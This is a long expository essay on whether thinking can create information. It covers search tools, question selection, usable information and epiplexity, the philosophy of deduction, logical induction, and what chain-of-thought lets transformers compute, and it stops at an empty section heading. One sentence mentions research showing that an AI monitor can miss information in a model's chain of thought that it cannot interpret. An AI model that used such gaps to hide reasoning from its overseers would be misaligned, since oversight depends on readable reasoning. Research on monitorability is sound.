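The same software can do either job. *What Are Tools Anyway?* gives the example of the database language SQL, in which one command calculates the square root of 16 divided by 10 and another reads names from a stored table. Running code becomes observation if the program downloads a page or reads a clock. Even a program with no outside connection can supply facts that its author built in, such as a table of public holidays. Tools that act can also bring in information if the model sees the outcome, such as a reply to an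 email or a measurement from a laboratory experiment.

Zhao and colleagues compared thinking with and without a search tool on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test built around information that is hard to find. One question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given that a 2023 article discussed allegory in the film and that someone with the same name as the article's author once won a certain architecture medal. With the search tool, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

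Thinking longer can help a model with a search tool in two ways. The model may run more or better searches, which brings in more information, or it may make better use of the pages it has already found. The experiment doesn't separate the two, but it does show that the same model can benefit a lot from extra thinking when it has access to relevant information and not at all when it doesn't.

### Choosing what to ask

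How much a model learns from an observation depends on what it chooses to look at, and it can work out what to look at by thinking. This effect is easy to measure in the game of twenty questions, where one player tries to identify the other's secret by asking yes-or-no questions.

Suppose the secret is one of 16 equally likely animals, which makes the uncertainty 4 bits. The answer to "Is it a penguin?" is yes only one time in 16 and carries about 0.34 bits on average. If four of the animals are birds, the answer to "Is it a bird?" carries an average of 0.81 bits. A question that splits the animals into two groups of eight yields 1 bit, the highest average possible for a yes-or-no question. Four questions that each halve the remaining animals always identify the secret one, while naming the animals one at a time takes between eight and nine questions on average.

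A player can compare these questions before asking any, because the comparison uses only the list of animals and general knowledge about them. The uncertainty stays at 4 bits during this planning and falls only when the player gets an answer.

Mistaken answers make each question less informative. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give a formula for this. If the player expects the true answer to be yes with probability p, and the reply is wrong with probability ε, the expected information is

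h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε),

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, as in Fano's inequality. An even split is still best. If one reply in ten is wrong, such a question yields 0.53 bits, the same as the report from the friend who was right about the coin nine times in ten.

Some questions are also hard to answer even for someone who knows the secret. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, deal with this by starting from how uncertain the answer is now and subtracting how uncertain it would still be, on average, if the player knew the secret. In their illustration, the player is looking for a man born in the 20th century:

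| Question | Uncertainty about the answer now | Uncertainty if the secret were known | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

All figures are in bits. The question about metal would reveal very little about who the person is. Its answer is hard to predict, which makes the question look promising, but knowing who the person was would hardly make the answer easier to predict.

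Choudhury and colleagues turned this calculation into a procedure. The model lists possible secrets, and a check removes any that conflict with earlier answers. The model then proposes several questions. A program uses the model's own probabilities to calculate how much information each question is expected to give, and asks the one with the highest expected information. They tested the procedure on 100 secret animals with GPT-4o, an older model that by default doesn't think before answering. It identified 45% of the animals when simply told to ask informative questions, 62% when it wrote a chain of thought before each question, and 93% with the full procedure. The answerer stayed the same, so the improvement came from choosing better questions and keeping better track of the answers.

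Removing only the check for conflicts with earlier answers lowered the success rate from 93% to 25%. The model still received the answers, but it kept considering animals that those answers had ruled out.

Grand and colleagues found something similar in a version of the board game Battleship, where a player looks for hidden ships by asking yes-or-no questions and firing shots. When the model proposed up to ten questions and a program calculated which was best, the expected information per question rose by as much as 0.227 bits. For Llama 4 Scout, a small model, the share of questions whose answers could give the player no new information fell from 18.5% to 0.2%. Better questions alone barely improved its aim, but its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.367 unaided to 0.764 when a program also worked out where to fire and when to stop asking. GPT-5 gained little from having its questions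 or shots calculated, perhaps because it already does something similar in its chain of thought.

Models also have trouble judging when they have asked enough. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems with some of the necessary facts left out. On logic problems, the models almost always recognised that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer. Models also differed in how well they used the information they had. When given the same finished list of questions and answers from a game of twenty questions, some identified the secret much more often than others.

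## Measures of information for a reasoner with limited computation

The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so working them out adds zero bits of mutual information, even though most people would learn something from the result. Mutual information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, doesn't count this gain because it places no limit on the reader's computation. Researchers have since defined measures for readers with limited computation. By these measures, computation alone can increase information, and some researchers conclude that this violates the data-processing inequality.

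### What a limited reader can predict

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the predictors a reader can use. A predictor takes evidence X and assigns a probability to each possible value of Y, the thing the reader wants to know. The family V is the set of all predictors available to the reader. It might contain every program that finishes within a second, or everything a certain neural network can compute with some setting of its weights. The reader must also be free to ignore the evidence, so for every prediction that a predictor in V can make, V must include a predictor that makes that same prediction whatever the evidence is.

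Each predictor pays a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the true value. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a half costs 1 bit and a quarter costs 2 bits. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can reach when it sees the evidence:

H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all f in V.

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true value y after seeing x. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without any evidence. The V-information, or usable information, is the difference between the two:

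I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information.

For example, suppose someone multiplies two random two-digit primes, and Y is the last digit of the smaller one. Two-digit primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so Y starts with about 2 bits of uncertainty. The product determines both primes, so its mutual information with Y is about 2 bits. Now suppose the reader can use only the last digit of whatever they see. The product 8,633 ends in 3, as do 1×3, 3×1, 7×9 and 9×7, so the smaller prime could still end in any of the four digits. The product gives this reader almost no usable information about Y. If someone factors it and writes "97 × 89", the reader sees the final 9 and gets the full 2 bits.

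V-information is never negative, and it is zero whenever X and Y are independent. So if a birthday had no influence on a model's weights, the weights contain no usable information about it for any reader, and processing them can't change that. V-information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information. Multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring the product is very hard, so for a limited reader the factors contain far more usable information about the product than the product does about the factors.

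*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates V-information by training one copy of a model to predict labels from texts and another to predict them from an empty input. It then compares the probabilities the two copies give to the right labels on new examples. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a well-known set of sentence pairs, in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For a small language model, the pairs contained 0.969 bits of usable information about the label. When the researchers hid every word the two sentences didn't share, 0.289 bits remained. Overlapping words alone therefore provided almost 30% of the usable information, although they shouldn't settle whether one sentence implies another. V-information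 counts anything that helps to predict the label, including shortcuts like this one.

### Decrypting a message

Xu and colleagues' main example is RSA, a common encryption method. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it takes a private key. The public key includes the product of two large primes. A reader with unlimited computation could factor that product and work out the private key, so for that reader the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text.

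Suppose the messages are reviews, half of them positive and half negative, and Y is which kind a review is. Let V be a family of ordinary language-processing functions that can always tell the two kinds apart in plain text but can't break the encryption. The plain text then contains 1 bit of usable information about Y. With the encrypted text, these functions can do little better than guess. Xu and colleagues write t for decryption and express the result as

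I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0.

Decryption raised the usable information from about zero to 1 bit, even though it used only the encrypted text and the keys.

A chain of thought can do the same for a language model. If V contains only what the network can compute in a single pass, a hard arithmetic question may contain little usable information about its answer. The question and the completed working together may contain all of it. An AI monitor supervising a model can also miss information in the model's chain of thought if the monitor can't interpret it, as Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*.

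### Separating structure from randomness

V-information requires someone to choose Y, the variable to be predicted. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure how much a reader with limited computation can learn from a body of data before anyone has chosen what to predict. They also object that V-information limits only the computation used to make a prediction. It assumes the best predictor in the family is available, regardless of how much data and computation are needed to find it.

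Their measure comes from an old idea about compressing data. To send someone a large file, one can first send a program that gives a probability to every possible file, and then use those probabilities to spell out the actual one. With a program P, spelling out the data X takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits. A more detailed program takes more bits to send but can make the second part shorter. Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. From these they choose the program P* that makes the two parts shortest in total, by minimising

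|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E means the average over possible data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X). The average length of the second part is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures the structure a reader can learn within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

For a million coin tosses, the best program assigns every sequence the same probability. That program is very short, but describing the tosses takes a million bits, so epiplexity is low and time-bounded entropy is high. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have little of either. For text, a long program that captures grammar and common facts can save more bits than it takes up, because it makes the rest of the text more predictable. When Finzi and colleagues estimated these quantities by training neural networks,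 web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by records of chess games. A set of small images had the lowest, though it contained the most information in total. More than 99% of that information was random detail, such as exact pixel values.

### A short seed and a million bits

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can reliably tell from coin tosses. Cryptography depends on such generators, though nobody has proved that they exist. Suppose one turns a 128-bit seed into a million-bit string. The seed determines the whole string, so the string's Shannon entropy is only 128 bits. A reader with unlimited computation could find a seed that produces the string by trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds.

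Finzi and colleagues prove that things look very different to a reader limited to polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For an output of n bits,

H_T ≥ n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the most by which any such reader can beat chance at telling the output from coin tosses. If ε is one in a billion, nε is only 0.001 bits. The time-bounded entropy is then at least about 999,998 bits out of a million. (Strictly, the theorem is about how these quantities grow as seeds get longer, so figures for a single length only illustrate it.)

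The proof turns any good compressor into a test for randomness. Suppose a fast program could usually describe the generator's output in 20 bits fewer than its full length. It would have to assign that output at least 2²⁰ times the probability that fair coin tosses do. Since probabilities add up to 1, it can do this for at most one string in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Coin tosses would therefore produce such a string at most about once in a million tries, while the generator would usually produce one. Checking for these strings would then be a fast way to tell the generator's output from coin tosses, which the definition of the generator rules out.

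In this example, a fixed program raises the time-bounded entropy from about 128 bits to about a million. Finzi and colleagues describe this as creating information through computation, but the program adds only unpredictability. The epiplexity of the output stays close to a small constant, so a reader with limited computation can learn almost nothing from it. Knowing the generator's code doesn't help, because the reader still lacks the seed.

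### Three rules for a row of cells

Computation can also produce structure that a limited reader can learn. Finzi and colleagues show this with elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, which researchers refer to by number.

The researchers took random rows of 64 cells and applied a rule 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first, using a dataset of 100 million tokens for each rule. Under every rule, the first row determines the last, so the last row has zero Shannon entropy for a reader who has the first.

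| Rule | What each cell does at every step | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Copies its left neighbour, or takes the opposite if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low |
| 54 | Changes its value if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the reversals cancel out after 48 steps, leaving the pattern shifted by 48 places. The models learned this quickly and then had nothing more to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and the models kept improving as they trained for longer. All three rules are equally short and run for the same number of steps, so how much a reader can learn from a computation depends on what it computes, and a long computation may produce only noise.

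Whether a result looks random also depends on the number of steps. In a separate experiment with only 8 steps of rule 30, a model learned to predict the outcome as well as theoretically possible. It did less well at working backwards from the outcome to the starting row.

Another experiment compared two ways of predicting the outcome of rule 54. Some models had to give the final row at once, while others first wrote out intermediate rows, as in a chain of thought. With a small compute budget, the models that answered at once did better. As their budget grew, they seemed to learn more of the travelling patterns and the results of collisions, so epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, the models that worked in steps suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned the short rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. If so, working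 in steps had removed the need to store many patterns. They expect such a drop to be unusual, because most natural data have no simple rule that a model could find with a realistic budget.

Epiplexity also depends on what the reader already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A model can learn a lot about crises from the simulated prices alone, but the epiplexity of those prices can collapse once the model has the program's code.

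Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data "irrespective of its content", so data with high epiplexity may not help with a particular task. They trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. The position-first format had higher epiplexity, probably because the model had to work out how the game could have reached that position. After further training on new tasks, models from the two formats did equally well on chess puzzles, but the model trained on the position-first format was much better at judging which side was ahead.

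Epiplexity also does not measure truth. A large collection of horoscopes written according to elaborate astrological rules could have high epiplexity. A model trained on it might learn those rules very well and still be no better at predicting anyone's future.

### Whether computation breaks the inequality

Xu and colleagues write that creating usable information through computation invalidates the data-processing inequality, and Ethayarajh and colleagues also call it a violation. Zhang and colleagues, including Ethayarajh, later wrote that it does not violate the inequality, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

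They agree about what decryption does but disagree about which quantity the inequality describes. The inequality remains true for mutual information, because decrypting a message leaves mutual information unchanged, but it is false for V-information. Finzi and colleagues note that the paper by Xu and colleagues never explicitly proves that it is false, but one counterexample is enough. For the reader who can use only the last digit, factoring the product raises the usable information from almost nothing to about 2 bits.

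The inequality holds for an unlimited reader because such a reader can process the original evidence and then do anything the processed evidence allows. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) uses this argument to prove a general version, which covers any way of scoring a choice among finitely many actions. The proof assumes that the reader can use any decision rule. A limited reader may be unable to do the processing, in which case having someone else do it can help. If the family V contains every predictor that does the processing and then applies a predictor from V to the result, the processing cannot increase V-information.

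Evidence can't reduce a limited reader's uncertainty about Y by more than the mutual information, provided that V includes a predictor that assigns each value of Y its overall frequency. Without the evidence, this reader is exactly as uncertain as an unlimited one, and with the evidence the reader is at least as uncertain. Xu and colleagues are right that computation can change what someone can predict, but their result gives no reason to think that a model could work out a fact about which its weights and prompt contain no information.

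### Information in the choice of function

Nottingham raises the same objection about decryption, that outside information can enter through the choice of processing function. Nottingham, who reports having no training in the field and invites corrections, accepts that processing helps in these examples but adds that someone had to learn how to process the data, usually from far more data than is included in the equations.

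The counterexample that subtracts the true average comes from *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021). For example, suppose a shop has 100 customers on an average day, and the owner is more likely to order new stock after a day with more customers than average. Someone who doesn't know the average can't do much with the report "103 customers", but can immediately use "3 more than average". Nottingham is right that the second report adds a fact that the first one lacked. The reader in this example lacks data, and more computation would not help. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under certain conditions, the information their reader can extract approaches the ordinary mutual information as the reader sees more data.

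The objection is weaker for RSA. Nottingham argues that someone who tried every possible decryption would need to know the language to pick out the real message from the gibberish. That is true of many ciphers, but with RSA in its basic form, they can check each candidate message without knowing the language, by encrypting it with the public key and comparing the result with the encrypted text. They do need to know the method, as Nottingham also says, but a method devised before the message existed contains no information about that particular message.

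*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a version of information theory that measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In this theory, there is also a limit on how much information a function can add: applying a function f to a string can increase the string's information about another string by at most K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, give or take a small constant. A program that subtracts 100 has to contain the number 100, which is the fact it adds to the shop's report. A program that factors numbers by trial division is only a few lines long and contains nothing about the factors of any particular number.

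A function that processes text with a language model could add a lot of information from the model's billions of weights. Nottingham's objection is strongest here, because those weights depend on everything in the training data. The ceiling that Zhao and colleagues derive already accounts for this, because it includes all the information the weights contain about the answer.

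## Deduction: how steps of reasoning reach conclusions a model did not have

Deduction means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. For example, the number 8,633 itself determines whether it is prime, so the answer is not uncertain in the sense that the argument against thinking longer requires. Axioms also fully determine the answers to far harder questions, including some that mathematicians have worked on for centuries. The data-processing inequality therefore places no useful limit on what a model can learn by deduction.

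### Why a theorem carries no information

The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone whose probabilities obey the rule must then be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having computed the digit. More generally, a person who gives some premises a probability of 1 must give the same probability to everything that follows from them.

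Learning that a statement with probability p is true provides −log₂ p bits of information. A theorem has probability 1, so learning it provides zero bits, whether or not anyone has proved it. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it doesn't measure the difference between a mathematician who can prove the theorem and one who has never thought of it.

Philosophers reached the same result in a different way. In the early 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed that the information in a sentence consists of the possibilities it rules out. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (D'Agostino, 2013) illustrates this with four possibilities for tomorrow's weather: rain and wind, rain only, wind only, or neither. If the four are equally likely, "rain and wind" rules out three and carries 2 bits, "rain" rules out two and carries 1 bit, and "rain or no rain" rules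 out none and carries 0 bits. The conclusion of a valid deduction rules out only possibilities that the premises together already rule out, so by this measure it adds no information.

Formal theories of knowledge have a similar consequence, which philosophers call logical omniscience. In these theories, people know whatever is true in every situation they consider possible. If the premises are true in all of those situations, so are their consequences, so anyone who knows the premises also knows every consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* describes this person as an ideal reasoner, which no real person comes close to being. An ideal reasoner who learned the rules of chess would know at once whether White can force a win.

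### The puzzle of informative deduction

In 1934, Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel posed the problem as a dilemma in which "inferences cannot be both valid and useful". If the premises don't contain the conclusion, the inference isn't valid, and if they do, we learn nothing new from it.

Carl Hempel answered that the novelty is psychological. Pythagoras's theorem asserts nothing beyond the postulates of geometry, but people who accept the postulates may not have noticed that they imply it. Jaakko Hintikka, who called the problem the "scandal of deduction", objected that this answer would make the work of mathematicians a kind of therapy for mental blocks. He thought deduction must also provide information in an objective sense.

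Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the trouble lies in our notation, and that in a suitable one we could see what follows from what just by looking. For simple statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table does this. It lists every combination of true and false, and a conclusion follows if it is true in every row where all the premises are true. But each additional statement doubles the number of rows, so three statements need 8 rows and a hundred need about 10³⁰. For logic that also uses "every" and "some", known as first-order logic, no procedure can decide in all cases whether a conclusion follows. Hintikka argued that a measure of information is of little use if people cannot calculate how much of it they have.

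Hintikka therefore separated two quantities. Depth information is Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, and deduction never increases it. Surface information treats a possibility as open until someone shows that it contains a contradiction. Deduction exposes these contradictions, so it can increase surface information. By Hintikka's account, this happens when an argument introduces new individuals, as when a geometer draws a line that the original problem didn't mention.

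The philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson criticised this solution for covering too little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only some deductions in first-order logic increase surface information. The others add none, and neither does any deduction in propositional logic, which uses only "and", "or", "not" and "if". Hintikka accepted the result for propositional logic because a truth table can settle any such deduction mechanically.

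D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, reply that a mechanical method may still take longer than anyone can wait. Computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for deciding every case in propositional logic. If the premises plainly contained the conclusion, it would be strange for finding it to take so long. D'Agostino and Floridi instead grade deductions by how deeply they nest temporary assumptions. For example, take these premises:

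- The meeting is on Monday or Tuesday.
- If it is on Monday, Ana can come.
- If it is on Tuesday, Ana can come.

It follows that Ana can come, but a reasoner at depth 0 can't reach this conclusion. Depth 0 allows only rules that work directly on established statements, such as the rule that goes from "Monday or Tuesday" and "not Monday" to "Tuesday". No useful rule applies here because the day hasn't been established. At depth 1, the reasoner may temporarily suppose that the meeting is on Monday, in which case Ana can come. If it instead supposes that the meeting isn't on Monday, the meeting must be on Tuesday, and Ana can come then too. Both suppositions lead to the same conclusion, so the reasoner can accept it and drop the suppositions. D'Agostino and Floridi call such suppositions virtual information because the premises don't contain them. Depth 2 allows a supposition within a supposition,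 and so on.

Greater depth requires more computation. One method decides what follows at depth k in time that grows no faster than n²ᵏ⁺², where n is the length of the problem. Doubling the length multiplies that limit by 4 at depth 0, by 16 at depth 1 and by 64 at depth 2. With unlimited depth, the system covers all of propositional logic, but the limit becomes exponential in n.

This gives an objective sense in which some deductions are more informative than others, but it doesn't account for length. A chain of ten thousand rules of the form "if A, then B" stays at depth 0, so it counts as uninformative, even though working through it by hand could take days.

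### Beliefs that improve through computation alone

Garrabrant and colleagues studied what it is reasonable to believe before you have worked everything out. They describe a computer running a program we know, whose output we don't know. The output may depend on a coin toss we didn't see, in which case the question is information-limited and no amount of thinking will help. Or the program may output whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, in which case the question is compute-limited, because we are unsure only until we compute the digit.

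Their theory, logical induction, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The reasoner posts new prices every day and must buy and sell at those prices. The traders are computer programs that choose trades based on the prices. On day n, each trader's computing time is limited to some fixed power of n. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works slowly through the consequences of some axioms and outputs what it has proved.

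Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover outputs the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. Every later share pays $1 at once, so the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs within the time limit can exploit it.

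Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices. In another of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, the prover has shown that at least one of two statements is true, without showing which. A share in one costs 20 cents and a share in the other costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and must pay at least $10. If the reasoner kept offering these prices, a trader could repeat the purchase forever. A reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually raise the two prices to a total of at least $1, even if nobody ever proves either statement.

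Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion, and they derive many good habits of reasoning from it. For example, if a fast program can list an endless series of theorems with very long proofs, the reasoner's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, perhaps long before the prover reaches that theorem. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying each theorem cheaply and waiting for its proof. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

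If no fast program can predict the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A reasoner that considers all ten digits equally likely has about 3.3 bits of uncertainty. Computing the digit removes that uncertainty, although mutual information does not change. As with usable information, the gain exists only for a reasoner with limited computation.

The reasoner can't predict whether further thought will raise or lower the probability it assigns to a statement. Its current probability approximately equals the one it expects to assign later, because otherwise it should have changed it already. It also learns to trust its later probabilities more than its current ones.

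Logical induction shows that a reasoner can systematically improve its beliefs without observing anything, using only the axioms and its own computation. The proof establishes that such a method exists, but the method is not practical. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. It also uses computation inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about. The proof doesn't imply that a language model's confidence in mathematical statements meets the logical induction criterion.

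People also learn without new observations, by explaining something to themselves, imagining a situation, drawing an analogy or reasoning. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls this "learning by thinking." A famous example is Galileo's argument about falling stones. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Someone who believes that heavy stones fall faster can find this contradiction by reasoning alone.

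Nuñez Hernández (2024) accounts for such gains by separating implication from deductive reasoning. Implication is a relation between statements that holds whether or not anyone notices it, while deductive reasoning is a mental process that can produce new knowledge. This removes Cohen and Nagel's dilemma, because validity depends on the relation and usefulness depends on the process. The account resembles Hempel's answer, but it needn't make the gain merely subjective, because the number of steps a certain kind of machine needs to reach a conclusion is a mathematical question. Researchers have answered part of that question for language models.

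### One pass and many

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In each layer, all positions in the text gather information from other positions and process it at the same time, so a single pass does a great deal of work in parallel but only a few steps in sequence.

A chain of thought lets a model carry out a longer sequence of steps, because each token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom for the next pass. Filler fixed in advance, such as "Let me think", carries no results forward, so it allows more parallel work but not a longer sequence of steps.

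Keeping track of objects as they change places shows the difference. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and the model gets a list of instructions for rearranging them:

| Instruction | New order |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cups | BACDE |
| Move the last cup to the front | EBACD |
| Reverse the row | DCABE |

If a model writes the new order after every instruction, each line is easy to write because it depends only on the latest order and the next instruction. A list of a thousand instructions takes a thousand such lines, but the lines don't get harder.

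A model that must answer at once has to combine the whole list within its fixed number of layers. It can take a shortcut by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, all pairs at the same time, turning 1,000 instructions into 500 longer ones, then 250, and so on until one remains. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million. Because the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays fixed, a network that relies on this shortcut will fail once the list is long enough. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, widely believe that no shortcut with a fixed number of rounds exists.

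Some long lists don't cause this trouble. A network can find out whether a list contains an odd number of 1s by counting them all at once, because their order doesn't matter. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a single layer was enough for this task.

### How much each length of chain allows

Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. Some gates compute "and", "or" or "not", and a majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what researchers have proved for inputs of length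 n:

| Tokens of working | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether a list has an odd number of 1s |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | No known gain |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | The order of the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |

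A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so 120 states are enough to track their order.

The second row matters because log n is tiny, about 20 for an input of a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, first proved a weaker limit for this case and could not find a reasoning problem on which so short a chain would help. A short chain may help a trained model in other ways, such as by prompting it to recall a fact, but the model needs a far longer chain to carry out a long calculation step by step.

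Merrill and Sabharwal's main result covers every length at once. If t is the number of tokens of working and CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with them, then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

ignoring logarithmic factors on the right. TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The left side means that a transformer can carry out t steps of any such machine by writing about t tokens. The right side means that those tokens can't do vastly more, roughly because each new token can only draw on the ones before it.

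To prove the left side, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate the machine. The transformer's weights can't hold a tape of unlimited length, so it writes down what the machine does at each step. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements to get its current position. It then looks for the last time the machine was there and reads what the machine wrote.

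The proof uses an idealised transformer. Each position attends equally to the highest-scoring earlier positions and can't attend to itself. The network also normalises its numbers in a slightly more flexible way than usual. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so it can count positions in texts of any length. The constructions that show what transformers can do require the special attention and normalisation, but the upper limits hold without them.

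Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, as in real hardware, and let the network's internal vectors grow with the logarithm of the input's length, n. They prove that with T tokens of working, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The transformer can evaluate the gates one after another, looking up earlier results as needed. At this lower precision, chains of about log n tokens again do not raise the theoretical limit on what the transformer can compute.

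Most statements about what transformers can't do depend on unproved conjectures. A transformer that answers at once is unable to track the five cups only if TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which contains the merging-in-pairs method. Nearly all complexity theorists expect that TC⁰ is smaller, but nobody has even ruled out that it contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

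Merrill and Sabharwal mention the problem of checking whether a set of if–then rules, such as "if A and B, then C", is consistent with some given facts. Under the same conjectures, a transformer that answers at once can't solve this problem for inputs of every length, but one with enough working can. D'Agostino and Floridi's system places all of these deductions at depth 0, where they count as uninformative, even though a transformer can miss the conclusion of a long chain if it doesn't write out the steps.

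A model may hold premises that determine an answer and still have no workable way to reach it. A transformer whose reasoning has polynomial length can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, so it can't settle every question in propositional logic unless P equals NP, which is conjectured to be false. In first-order logic, no chain of reasoning, however long, can settle every question.

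### Expressing a computation and learning it

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model with such weights will write the right steps when asked an ordinary question. They also concern inputs of every length, while a real model accepts a limited amount of text, so a network with enough layers might track the cups through any list that fits. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting these results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

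Li and colleagues trained transformers on large amounts of artificial data for four tasks. One was arithmetic with remainders, which is easy to do in parallel. The others were combining permutations, repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating a circuit gate by gate, all of which researchers believe require many sequential steps. On those three tasks, models that answered immediately needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out their working succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

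This is good evidence that the limit on sequential steps affects training in practice. But the researchers already knew the right method for each task and could supply as many worked examples as they liked. Nobody can do that for an unsolved problem, where most of the difficulty is finding out which steps to take.

### A proof that nobody had

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 is an example of deduction reaching a new conclusion. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow, starting from smooth conditions, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. No experiment could have settled this, because the result is about the equations, not any real fluid. An ideal reasoner could have derived the answer from the definitions alone, but OpenAI needed thousands of agents to do so.

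The agents could consult a stored snapshot of the internet, so they did not work from the axioms alone. According to a Live Science article of September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of the idea came to the agents from outside, and the result is weaker evidence of what they could have found alone. But it is no weaker as evidence about deduction, because whoever had the idea first also reached it by reasoning, not by observing a fluid.

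### How errors build up

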